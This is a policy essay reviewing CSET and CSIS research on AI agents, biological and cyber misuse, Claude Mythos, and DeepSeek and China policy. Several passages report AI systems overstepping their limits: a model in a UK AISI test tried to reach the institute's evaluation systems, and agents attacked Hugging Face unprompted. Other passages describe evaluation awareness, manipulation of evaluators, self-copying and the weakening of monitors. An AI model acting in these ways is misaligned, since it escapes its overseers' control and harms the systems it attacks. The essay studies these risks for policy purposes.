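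In 2024 CSET described gaming a test as something developers do to get a good score, but now models do it themselves. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, once misconfigured a cyber test so that it was impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. An agent with internet access can do real harm during a test, which weakens CSET's assurance that tests only measure stand-ins for harm. After the July 2026 incident, the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and added real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

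### The May 2024 workshop on AI agents

The last part of CSET's 2024 series, *Multimodality, Tool Use, and Autonomous Agents*, explains that language models need relatively little adaptation to control software and machines. In May, CSET held a workshop on what that would mean for policy. Eighteen people wrote the resulting report, *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), including legal scholars and researchers from Google DeepMind, METR and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA.

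In its explainer on agents, CSET declined to draw a line between agents and other AI systems. It described a system as more agentic the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it plans for itself, and the more it acts directly instead of advising a person. An AI that runs a whole company would be far more agentic than a personal assistant that orders dinner. Developers usually build agents by wrapping a language model in software that turns its text into actions, such as opening a web page, and feeds the results back to the model.

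The agents of 2024 were unreliable. When the workshop asked one to reserve a particular book at a particular library in Washington, it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Errors add up over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. It would complete a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time at 99 percent reliability per step, and about 90 percent at 99.9 percent. Small gains in reliability per step therefore make much longer tasks possible.

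The workshop discussed seven kinds of risk: accidents, misuse, unclear responsibility, loss of privacy, dependence on agents, collusion between agents, and effects on jobs. Several bear on control:

- Under accidents, Toner and colleagues write that developers may be unable to guarantee what an agent will do, or to explain why if it "does go off the rails".
- Under dependence, they warn that people may lose skills and become vulnerable to their agents and the companies behind them, which is a small-scale version of passive loss of control.
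- Under collusion, they raise the possibility that agents will coordinate in ways people cannot easily observe.

They also thought that testing the underlying model was not enough, because much of an agent's behavior depends on the systems it interacts with, and that without more realistic test environments, people would discover the risks mainly through what agents did in the real world. Brookings' *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* likewise describes many existing tests as ill-suited to systems that act on their own over time. Toner and colleagues also suggested collecting data on agents' effects, including how much AI companies use them to automate their own research. CSET held a workshop on that kind of automation the following year.

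#### Technical and legal guardrails

The technical proposals aim to make agents visible and keep them under users' control. Developers could give agents identifiers, log what they do and monitor them as they work. Users need a way to stop an agent and, where possible, undo its actions. An agent could also ask for approval before taking a step it cannot reverse, and log in with credentials that limit what it may do. Detailed logs help investigators but also contain private information, and an agent that keeps asking for permission is less useful.

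Most of these measures assume that the agent cooperates. Toner and colleagues discuss how to stop an agent without causing further damage, but not how to handle one that works around the stop. Monitoring depends less on cooperation, and they mention using AI to monitor AI, though this makes the system more complex and opaque. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that AI monitoring of AI is now common practice. They also find that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they expected.

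The legal discussion was mostly about who pays when an agent causes harm. Under American tort law, a person may be liable for failing to take reasonable care (negligence), for harm from an abnormally dangerous activity even if they were careful (strict liability), or for selling a defective product. The participants did not choose among these. Negligence often depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm, which is hard to establish for a system whose makers cannot fully explain its behavior.

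Another possibility is agency law, which can make an employer liable for an employee's acts. One coauthor of the report has supported applying it to AI, and another has expressed reservations. The analogy is weakest when an agent does something very different from what its user wanted, because it is then unclear on whose behalf it acted. Juries also consider normal industry practice when they judge negligence, so the safety promises companies made in Seoul in 2024 could acquire some legal force. But liability mainly provides a remedy after harm has occurred, as Toner and colleagues note, so it would be little help if people lost control of AI and could not regain it.

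### Product defect, misuse or loss of control

The explainers on steering treat a model's failures as product defects if the user is innocent and as misuse otherwise. Ji and colleagues write that whether a safeguard works often depends on how determined the user is to get harmful text. They mention AI alignment only in a footnote, where they call it a broader research area. The workshop report includes alignment among accidents. None of these texts presents loss of control as a separate danger, and CSET mostly treated it as ordinary unreliability rather than as part of competition with China.

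That was a reasonable way to describe a chatbot in 2023, when an error usually ended in a bad answer. It also taught officials about a weakness they would need to understand later, since it can become dangerous when a system has a broad goal and access to the real world. Scientific American wrote of the 2026 incidents that agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage", and relayed computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's view that the behavior has roots in an older machine-learning problem. But the word "defect" suggests a fault that the maker can find and repair, and an official who had read only the 2023 primer would not have expected a model to recognize that it was being tested.

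CSIS's own introduction to testing, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, has a different emphasis. Its first part is about misalignment. CSIS argues that policymakers are starting to address misuse but know less about models that act against their developers' intentions. It acknowledges that the most worrying behavior has appeared only in deliberately constructed stress tests, but calls the results an "urgent warning" because the researchers who ran the tests could neither fully explain the behavior nor confidently prevent it.

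## Research on biological and cyber misuse

CSIS's guide to testing was based on the premise that policymakers knew more about misuse than about models that act against their developers. The two centers' own research also gave misuse sustained attention that loss of control mostly did not receive. Between 2023 and 2026 they published detailed studies of how AI might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Their researchers explained how the harm could occur, recommended measures against it, and returned to the subject as models improved.

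### AI and biological weapons

In *AI and Biorisk* (late 2023), Steph Batalis, a biotechnology research fellow at CSET, compared what a malicious person could do without AI with what AI would add. She thought people could already do a good deal without it. More than 237,000 students took the US Advanced Placement biology exam in 2022, and online courses, student competitions and factory training teach basic techniques that someone could misuse. But a person who understands a technique may still fail in the laboratory, and she thought this would limit beginners.

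AI's contribution to biological risk depends on the user and the tool. A chatbot can explain terms and gather scattered information for a beginner, though Batalis found it unclear whether this helps more than an internet search. A chatbot might also tempt people who had assumed they could not make biological weapons. An expert gains little from a chatbot but more from a biological design tool, an AI model that predicts or generates biological molecules. In 2023, beginners were unlikely to succeed with these tools, which required extensive scientific and programming knowledge.

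Batalis also considered unintended harm. A chatbot might suggest an experiment and leave out the safety precautions, or a molecule might behave differently in a living organism than a design tool predicted. Unlike in a loss of control, where the AI system itself acts, a person still has to carry out the experiment, so ordinary laboratory safety rules can catch the mistake.

Because biological harm does not require AI, Batalis wanted safeguards at several points, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA, better safety training for researchers, and clearer rules for research that makes pathogens more dangerous. She asked policymakers to specify whom they are trying to stop, since conditions on federal research grants would not stop a lone attacker who never applies for one. Her toolkit *Anticipating Biological Risk* (2024) again treated AI as one source of biological danger among several.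 CSET cited it in *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*, its response to a request for information.

Georgia Adamson and Gregory C. Allen were more worried in CSIS's August 2025 paper *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, which described how the barriers to making biological weapons had been falling for nearly a century. The US biological weapons program employed about 4,500 people during the Second World War. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the steps with fewer than two dozen technical members, though its biological attacks failed. Adamson and Allen feared that chatbots would soon further reduce the need for experts, putting such weapons within reach of "evil morons", and that future design tools might produce more harmful pathogens.

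Much of their evidence about chatbots came from the companies that make them. OpenAI had written in February 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In an Anthropic trial of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped people with planning, one employee scored 91 percent, above the company's danger threshold of 80 percent, but the average was below it. In an outside study, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. These tests measure knowledge and planning, so they don't show whether a beginner could do the physical work, the step that Batalis had stressed.

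Adamson and Allen also reported evidence against their argument. Experts writing in December 2024 knew of no case of anyone using a biological AI tool to cause real-world harm. The US National Academies found in March 2025 that design tools could not create a self-replicating pathogen. Adamson and Allen answered that "no serious approach to national security" can focus only on risks that have already occurred, and cited Pearl Harbor and September 11.

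CSIS writers accepted forecasts as grounds for action more readily when the threat was terrorism than when it was loss of control of AI models, although the same argument would support early work on loss of control. A year earlier, Adamson and Allen had left that risk out of their proposals for the AI safety institutes, and Mehta later defended state AI laws partly because they addressed "substantiated areas of harm".

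CSIS made three recommendations on biology:

1. Congress should fund NIST and CAISI properly. The administration had proposed cutting NIST's budget by $325 million, or nearly 30 percent.
2. CAISI should test the most powerful biological design tools, including those made by universities and nonprofits. Epoch AI, a research group, had found that fewer than 3 percent of 370 biological models had any safeguards.
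3. The government should develop a common system that uses AI to screen DNA orders.

The third proposal would change how companies that make DNA to order screen requests. They now compare requests with official lists, and the main US list has only 63 entries. A design tool could produce something dangerous that matches none of them. In tests, several companies' software missed AI-altered versions of known toxins, though improvements raised detection to as much as 97 percent. Under the CSIS proposal, AI would predict what a requested sequence does. Harmless orders would go through without delay, and the most dangerous would be stopped and reported to the government.

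### Whether AI favors attackers or defenders

Andrew Lohn, who had co-written CSET's primer on steering chatbots, studied how AI might change cyber conflict. Scholars of international relations use the term "offense-defense balance" for how easy it is to attack compared with defending. When attacking is easier, rivals have more reason to attack, and conflict becomes more likely.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, such as that they need only one success. He also collected nine that defenders do, such as that they control the networks where the fight takes place. To these he added 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict gathered by Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Robert Jervis. He then considered how each argument would change at five levels of AI progress, from the status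 quo to systems that break apparently hard limits, and how widely the technology might spread.

Lohn organized other people's arguments and did not measure anything himself. He did not judge whether the arguments were correct, and he called his own assessments preliminary. He listed 44 expected effects but found no overall winner, because attackers and defenders have too many different goals. For example, if AI made all cyber activity cheaper, defenders might save more because they spend more, but attackers could use their savings to attack more often.

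In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) argued that defenders need AI that performs simple tasks without errors, because a faulty security update can do as much damage as an attack. Attackers can tolerate errors and gain more from originality. Lohn therefore advised policymakers that funders and benchmark designers should reward reliability, which currently earns AI developers less attention than novelty. He also recommended funding provably secure software and ways to update systems without shutting them down. He thought AI was likely to strengthen defenses as long as it did not find vulnerabilities faster than defenders could handle them.

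He also found layered defenses promising. If, for example, an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting past each of three independent barriers, a single attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a thousand independent attempts have about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. A fourth such barrier cuts that to about 10 percent.

Real attempts are rarely independent. CSET researchers note in a mathematical study that when worms or botnets attack a given target en masse, the attempts typically all fail or all succeed. AI could let attackers vary each attempt and learn from earlier failures. By December 2025, Lohn was more worried about this. According to CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), he warned in an op-ed that adaptive attackers working at large scale could break down layered defense.

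### Claude Mythos and the cyber tests of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic later added partners whose software many other organizations rely on. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

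Outside testing supported much of this. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, work that would take human professionals days. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence and relayed skeptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks.

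The British institute has tracked AI's cyber abilities since 2023, making its tests harder as the models improved. It began by questioning chatbots, moved on to hacking puzzles (capture-the-flag challenges), and now also simulates multi-step attacks. It tested Mythos Preview in controlled evaluations on vulnerable networks, so the results don't show that the model would defeat an alert security team.

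CSIS published two quite different responses to Mythos. One was *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a spring blog post in which former intern Jiwon Lim argued that AI was mostly making old methods of attack faster and cheaper. Lim said the biggest gains went to moderately skilled groups, which could check AI's output but had lacked the resources to work at scale. Lim called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" and advised against building policy around "speculative worst-case scenarios".

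A former intern's blog post is weak evidence of what CSIS as a whole thought, and Lim described the threat only "for the time being". But in July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Lim's account of what criminals were doing could be accurate and still be a poor guide for policymakers to the risk of AI agents attacking on their own.

CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a longer mid-year report, urged every organization that uses business software to strengthen its defenses, ideally within months. It supported the 30-day review of new models in Trump's June order, which singles out only cyber capabilities. CSIS wanted reviewers to check also whether models could help with biological or nuclear weapons, and whether they showed "dangerous misaligned behaviors", such as manipulating evaluators or copying themselves to other servers. Misalignment is only a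 small part of this report on hackers, but the report names it as a separate problem and makes a recommendation about it.

CSET mentioned Mythos and GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for biological research, in a news item about companies restricting access to their most capable models because of biological and cyber risks. It also asked who should govern access to such systems.

### Judging how likely misuse is

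*The PPOu Framework* (2024), by Josh A. Goldstein of CSET and Girish Sastry of OpenAI, proposes a way to assess how likely people are to misuse an AI system. Assessors first choose a system and a harmful use, which they might find by asking experts, studying past incidents or considering policymakers' concerns. The assessment then has three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. In its summary, CSET emphasizes that the method covers only the likelihood of misuse and leaves its severity to other research.

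The table applies their questions to the evidence above and to Lim's examples.

| Stage and question | Common methods | Biology | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility: can the system do it at all? | Red teaming by people or AI | OpenAI found that a model could help experts plan to reproduce a known threat | Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws |
| Performance: how well? | Benchmarks, experiments, comparison with other tools | o3 beat 94 percent of virologists on a test | Mythos Preview built working exploits in 72.4 percent of attempts |
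| Observed use: do people do it? | Monitoring, investigations, incident databases | No known harm from biological AI tools by December 2024 | An AI-run espionage campaign in 2025, and a breach of nine Mexican agencies |

There is evidence of cyber misuse at all three stages. Lim writes that in the Mexican case, one operator directed every step of the intrusion but used Claude Code and ChatGPT to work much faster. The evidence for biological misuse still comes from the first two stages. The absence of known biological cases is only partly reassuring, because attackers hide what they do and a single success could be catastrophic.

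A failed test is also hard to interpret, because the model might succeed with a better prompt, extra tools or another try. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They suggest adding a safety margin by treating a model that comes close to a dangerous ability as plausibly having it. They also write that a company's employees know its models best but may play down risks when testing them, and that outside contractors may have to sign agreements that restrict what they can say. An AI safety institute could oversee the testing instead.

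The framework assumes a person who wants to do harm. A researcher could adapt its first two stages to loss of control by testing whether a model can deceive its operators and how well. In the third stage, the researcher would instead need to test whether the model does so without being asked.

### Should misuse come first?

The centers' research supports a strong case for giving misuse priority. Officials know who many of the adversaries are, such as North Korean hackers or Akira, a criminal group that has attacked more than 250 organizations. Governments can indict, sanction or try to deter them. Agencies already have relevant powers and staff. The health and agriculture departments maintain the list of dangerous biological agents, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian networks. Tests for misuse risks also exist, and the US safety institute's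 early guidance was specifically about misuse.

Batalis's work adds another reason, since better biosecurity is useful even if fears about AI are exaggerated. By contrast, much of the work on loss of control would have little value if AI systems reliably did what people wanted.

The main reply is that safeguards against bad users don't stop a model from misbehaving unprompted. Project Glasswing limited Mythos Preview to organizations that Anthropic trusted, but limiting access doesn't protect against a model that ignores its users' wishes. On April 29, three months before the July break-ins, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argued in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, that policymakers should not view the model solely in terms of misuse and that loss of control should guide the response.

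The usual categories of attackers also shape what analysts notice. Lohn sorted attackers into states, criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and insiders, using categories from the Canadian government and IBM. All six groups consist of people, so an analyst using the list in July 2026 would have had no category for an AI agent that attacked on its own initiative.

Existing government authority over biological and cyber misuse makes it easier to address, but also means another study of misuse may add less than a first study of a danger that no agency is clearly responsible for.

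Defenders of the misuse-first approach can answer that many protections work regardless of who is attacking. A patched server resists an AI agent as well as a criminal, and a DNA synthesis company can reject a dangerous order whoever placed it. This argument works well for potential targets outside AI companies but is much weaker inside them, where a model may already have the access that an intruder would need to steal.

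### Measures that help with both risks

Research on misuse and loss of control overlaps most clearly in testing, because skills that make a model useful to a hacker could also help it escape control. But a test of ability doesn't show what the model would do on its own. UK AISI directed Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access, which is the right design for judging what a malicious user could achieve. To learn about loss of control, evaluators also have to give a model an ordinary task and see whether it attacks anything. The review that CSIS proposed could include both kinds of test.

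Incident reporting could also serve both purposes if designed for them. CSIS wanted CISA to design a national system for tracking cyber breaches, and a new federally funded research center to take over the routine work. The system would help identify attackers, "whether states or criminals". It would need another category for AI systems that act without instructions, and developers would have to report incidents on their own computers. Otherwise investigators might mistake an agent's attack for a criminal's, especially since, as Lim notes, AI-written code lacks the personal habits that help analysts identify an attacker.

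Securing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, protects against theft and could also stop the model from copying itself elsewhere. IAPS's *After Mythos* recommended that the National Security Agency offer voluntary threat detection to AI developers and to data centers that hold frontier weights. It estimated that Chinese AI was seven to eight months behind the American frontier, so stealing weights could save a rival much of that time. Companies would also have to monitor their own AI agents as closely as they watch for outside intruders to guard against loss of control.

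Securing a model's weights does not help once the developer publishes them. The developers of Evo, an open biological model, left viruses that infect people out of its training data. Within weeks, according to CSIS, other scientists had trained it further on data from a harmless family of such viruses.

Lohn also recommended that critical systems keep manual controls and that their operators keep the skills to use them. He warned against giving one AI system access to all of an industrial plant's controls without correspondingly strong security. He was thinking of attackers who might seize or disable such a system, but the same precautions would limit the damage if the system itself stopped following instructions. Operators who keep practicing are also less likely to drift into passive loss of control.

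## Research on China: DeepSeek, Chinese safety policy and talks with Beijing

In 2024, many people in Washington would have been surprised by the estimate that Chinese AI trails the American frontier by only seven to eight months. The Chinese company DeepSeek changed their minds in January 2025. Analysts at CSIS and CSET explained its success mostly in terms of chips, money and influence. They wrote much less about whether anyone could keep control of such models, and the two countries' shared interest in that question came up mainly in talks between their governments. In September 2026, however, a CSET report argued that winning the AI race did not guarantee any benefit.

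### Why DeepSeek surprised Washington

In December 2024 DeepSeek published V3, a general-purpose language model. On January 20, 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration, it released R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Anyone could download and run either model. A week later DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and the chip designer Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, told colleagues that people were calling this AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, 2026).

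According to CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, most people thought the United States had a decisive advantage in the best language models, partly because its companies could afford enormous numbers of Nvidia chips. The Biden administration had restricted China's access to those chips to protect that advantage. DeepSeek's R1 model called that belief into question, because Chinese labs seemed to be finding ways to do more with less computing power.

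Gregory C. Allen, then the director of the Wadhwani AI Center, gave a longer and more skeptical answer in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published on March 7, 2025. He thought DeepSeek's efficiency was predictable. Epoch AI had estimated that better algorithms make AI about 3 times more efficient each year, while available computing power grows 4.6 times. Together they multiply performance by 13.8 each year, or by more than 36,000 over four years. Allen called this calculation highly oversimplified, but it shows why he expected somebody to reach DeepSeek's efficiency around that time. He was surprised that a Chinese lab did it, with a technical team educated almost entirely in China.

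DeepSeek also had more resources than its sudden fame suggested. It is a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm and had experience making computers run faster. By mid-2022 High-Flyer had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced in the world. Only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, had that many.

### Cost and chips

The best-known number about DeepSeek is the reported $5.576 million cost of training V3, based on 2,788,000 hours of chip time at an assumed $2 an hour. Allen pointed out that DeepSeek had said clearly that this covered only the final, successful training run. It left out hundreds of earlier experiments and the later fine-tuning. SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm, put the spending on servers alone at $1.63 billion.

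The chips were Nvidia H800s, which existed because of a flaw in the first American export controls. The October 2022 rules blocked only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of connections between chips, so Nvidia needed to reduce just one of them. It slowed the A100's connections by blowing some of the tiny electrical fuses it uses to switch off defective parts after manufacturing. The resulting chip, the A800, was legal to sell in China. The H800 was a similarly reduced version of a newer chip and took only minor re-engineering. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not close the gap until October 2023.

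Commentators concluded from DeepSeek's success that export controls had failed and that advanced AI did not need huge numbers of chips. Allen accepted part of the first conclusion and rejected the second. American and Chinese firms had been working on efficiency long before the controls, so the controls did not cause that work. Nobody could say how much further along China would be with unlimited chips. Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so each one kept out of China went to another customer, usually an American one. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had also said in 2024 that money was not the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

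Allen worried more about the Chinese technology company Huawei than about DeepSeek, because export controls would stop mattering if China could make enough AI chips itself. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Each of Huawei's best AI chips needs two dies, so these would be enough for a million chips, but about a quarter fail during final assembly. That leaves roughly 750,000, each with about 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's H100 when running a finished model. Allen thought Huawei and DeepSeek could plausibly build a million-chip cluster, but the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would have to supply the remaining chips, and only about 20 percent of its dies were fully functional.

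Allen's sources for these figures were mostly anonymous, so readers cannot check them against the Financial Times report he rejected, which put SMIC's yield at 40 percent. His policy advice depends less on the exact numbers. He wanted the government to stop smuggling and keep Huawei from becoming a real alternative to Nvidia. The agency trying to stop smuggling had fewer than 600 employees to cover all US dual-use technology exports. He thought even very aggressive controls would give the United States a lead of no more than a year or two.

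CSET's researchers shared much of this concern but studied other parts of the supply chain. Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise tracked chipmaking equipment, where Toner had seen the strongest case for controls. In July 2025 they reported that Chinese toolmakers were gaining market share. In September 2026, according to CSET's *Compete*, they found that the gains had continued, particularly in machines that etch wafers or deposit material on them. These findings support Allen's fear that China will gradually stop depending on foreign equipment.

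CSET analyst Jack Corrigan wrote in DefenseScoop on December 17, 2024, the same month that DeepSeek released V3, that the first national security memorandum on AI put too much emphasis on "frontier" models from a few large companies. He feared that this would stifle other innovation and leave the government reliant on expensive systems. DeepSeek's efficiency made his argument more attractive, but Allen's objection also applies to it, since American companies can use DeepSeek's published methods on much larger clusters.

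### The safety of open release

Once people have downloaded an open model's weights, the developer can't withdraw them, correct them or see how people use them, as it could if the model stayed on its own servers. If a later version turned out to deceive its operators or copy itself to other machines, no company could switch off all the copies. But open release also has a safety advantage, because outside researchers can examine the model without asking permission.

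Allen discusses neither side of this, but he gives two other reasons why open publication matters. American firms can copy DeepSeek's methods, and enthusiastic open-source programmers might improve the software for Huawei's chips, which Huawei's own employees had called "difficult and unstable to use".

The people he quotes make the omission more noticeable. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the overview of catastrophic risks with a heading for "rogue AIs", is quoted once, on how research secrets leak at parties in San Francisco. Miles Brundage, who wants developers to be able to prove that their systems are safe, is quoted on the demand for chips. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is quoted three times, on training costs, distillation and the supply of chips to China, less than four months after Amodei called loss of control a serious concern at the San Francisco meeting of safety institutes.

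One of the Amodei remarks that Allen used, on distillation, came from an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk. Allen left out Amodei's statement in the same interview that DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other Anthropic had tested at withholding information about biological weapons. Amodei also said he did not think current models were dangerous in this way yet.

The last of the 21 numbered judgments in Allen's paper on export controls is about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. He expected American firms to get there first and wrote that export controls had given them time "to win the race to AGI" and then turn the victory into lasting advantages. Although the paper was broad enough to include this subject, he did not ask whether people would be able to control what they had built. He wrote about the lead only as something to extend,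 but a lead of a year or two could also allow slower and more careful testing, so someone worried about losing control of AI could support the same export controls for that reason.

CSET's analysts mostly wrote about open release as a source of influence. In "China's Overlooked AI Strategy" (*Foreign Affairs*, July 2025), Dohmen and Owen Daniels, a co-author of *Decoding Intentions*, argued that open models such as R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 were challenging American dominance and changing who has influence abroad. A country whose companies and universities build on Chinese models may come to depend on Chinese technology, much as others now depend on American software. According to CSET, John Bansemer and Kyle Miller also emphasized R1's effect on global competition, in a piece for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank.

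Miller later told WIRED that when OpenAI released its own open models, the US military and defense contractors were interested because they could run them offline and adapt them to sensitive work. The same point applies to the Chinese armed forces and DeepSeek. In these arguments, at least as CSET summarizes them, whether an open model is useful or threatening depends on who adopts it. CSET had explained in its primers how easily users can strip a model's safeguards, but its China analysts did not raise this when they wrote about R1.

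### What China says about AI safety

China published rules on AI safety earlier and in more detail than the United States did, and CSET translated some of them into English. The Chinese term *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official text about AI *anquan* may concern accidents, hackers or the stability of the government.

CSET's translations include the 2024 basic safety requirements for companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public. An appendix lists 31 risks that companies have to check for in their training data and their models' answers. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, followed by discrimination, breaches of commercial rules and violations of people's rights. Most of the risks concern what a chatbot might tell its users, so readers can learn a good deal about censorship from the list but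 little about loss of control.

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024, includes the possibility that AI systems could acquire outside resources, replicate themselves and try to take control from people. It describes the danger more plainly than Frank did in his account of Bletchley, where China had also signed the declaration. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made voluntary commitments on testing and transparency similar to those that companies had made in Seoul.

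Some of China's most senior computer scientists have been blunter. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a 2024 article in *Science* that warned that humans could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI. Chinese researchers also ran the experiments behind the report of models copying themselves that Colin Shea-Blymyer mentioned after the Paris summit. He treated the report as evidence about AI in general, not about China.

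CSET's work on China's AI ambitions gives a very different impression. In *China's Embodied AI* (December 2025), William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang, Valentin Weber and Daniel Chou argue that China sees robots and drones both as a business and as a path to AGI. American companies have concentrated on large models, while China keeps several paths open. If Hannas and colleagues are right, rules that identify dangerous AI by the computing used to train a model, as Biden's order did, could miss part of what China is building. Their conclusion was about "AI dominance", but they could also have pursued this implication for safety rules.

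At CSIS, Allen instead quoted the 2017 national strategy, which called for major breakthroughs by 2025, and described a February 2025 meeting at which Huawei's founder told Xi Jinping that worries about chips had eased. These sources show how much the government wants to succeed in AI, but they were unlikely to reveal whether it fears the technology.

#### Sincere concern or diplomatic tactic

Beijing's concern about AI safety may be sincere. Its frameworks are in Chinese and address Chinese companies, so impressing foreigners cannot be their only purpose. A ruling party that works hard to control what its citizens read also has strong reasons to dislike a machine it can't control. The scientists who signed the warnings include government advisers and heads of major institutes, and their statements could embarrass officials who want faster growth.

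A skeptic would answer that the framework has no penalties and the company commitments are voluntary. China also gains from talking about safety, because it can present itself as responsible to developing countries, press for rules made at the United Nations, where it has many friends, and use the same meetings to object to export controls. Since China is behind, it would also benefit if the leader slowed down. DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download a month after making its safety commitments.

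Both accounts can be true, because scientists, regulators and diplomats have different aims, and the same official may want safer AI and more chips. Looking for actions that require China to give something up, as *Decoding Intentions* suggests, is a better test than guessing at motives. Delaying a strong model because it failed a safety test would be one such action. Voluntary pledges, whether Chinese or American, would not count for much. By this standard, there is better public evidence from 2024 and 2025 that Chinese scientists are concerned than that the state is showing restraint.

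The test has a limit. A government could sincerely fear loss of control and still race because it does not trust its rival to stop, a reason Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave in 2019.

### Whether winning the race pays

The White House called its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". By 2026 several writers were questioning what winning would achieve. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argued that the contest with China is not a race and not worth pursuing. Liu and Widder objected that a preoccupation with who is ahead keeps people from asking basic questions.

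Andrew Lohn made a related argument from inside a center that CSET's founders had staffed to study China. In CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, published in September 2026, he accepts that countries compete but denies that leading in AI guarantees any benefit. He describes a chain with four stages:

1. A country develops better AI than its rival.
2. It puts that AI to use.
3. The AI gives it a specific competitive advantage, for example in finance or cybersecurity.
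4. It turns that advantage into a result worth having, such as profit or a military victory, although its rival is trying to stop it.

The chain can break at any stage. If a leading country had a hypothetical 70 percent chance of succeeding at each stage, it would reach the end only about 24 percent of the time. Most policy stops at the second stage, but Lohn thinks that neither developing nor deploying a technology is a sufficient goal.

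Lohn sorts competitive advantages into eight types and illustrates them with game theory, athletics, chess, cybersecurity and finance. Better AI is decisive in some cases, but in others it helps substantially, hardly helps at all, or is counterproductive. He expects few decisive cases, because other bottlenecks remain, rivals take countermeasures, and a lead in AI may be "too small and fleeting".

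The last stage requires what Lohn calls a theory of victory, an account of how an advantage leads to success against an opponent who resists. He distinguishes six kinds, including dominance, denial and cooperation. Dominance means forcing a weaker competitor to accept one's will, and he considers it the main American approach to AI. Denial means keeping a rival from reaching its goals, as export controls are meant to do. Cooperation means seeking outcomes in which both sides gain, for example by sharing a supply chain.

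Allen's 2025 paper describes the first stage of Lohn's chain in detail. For the last stage, Allen hopes the United States will win the race to AGI and use the victory "to try and build more durable strategic advantages", but he doesn't describe how. He also expects a lead of a year or two at most, and Lohn doubts that such a small, temporary advantage will be decisive. Allen could reply that AGI is an exception, since a system as capable as a person at most tasks might remove the bottlenecks Lohn lists. Participants in CSET's 2025 workshop on automated research disagreed about whether it would.

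The report is good evidence that the competition framing had critics at CSET, but weaker evidence that the center's thinking changed, because CSET has no house view and Lohn was speaking for himself. The CSET governance team describes its work as "at the intersection of AI governance and international competition". Still, another item on the center's Compete page calls national security "only one dimension" of the rivalry, so Lohn was not alone in wanting a wider view.

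Lohn's argument would hold even if AI systems always followed instructions. He questions whether the winner of an AI race gains much, while people who worry about loss of control fear that the winner could be the first to suffer. His category of counterproductive advantages could include that case, since an army that deploys an agent it can't correct has weakened itself. But in his chain, AI is something its owner directs, and the abstract does not mention systems that act against their owners. A policymaker persuaded by Lohn would race more selectively but might still neglect the risk of losing control.

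### Talks on AI risk

Researchers who study a country ask what its government wants and what it can do. Those who study China write about safety when they assess whether Chinese models have safeguards or whether Chinese officials mean what they sign, and when they discuss the terms of an agreement. An AI agent that escapes an American company's test environment has no obvious place in this research until American and Chinese officials discuss it.

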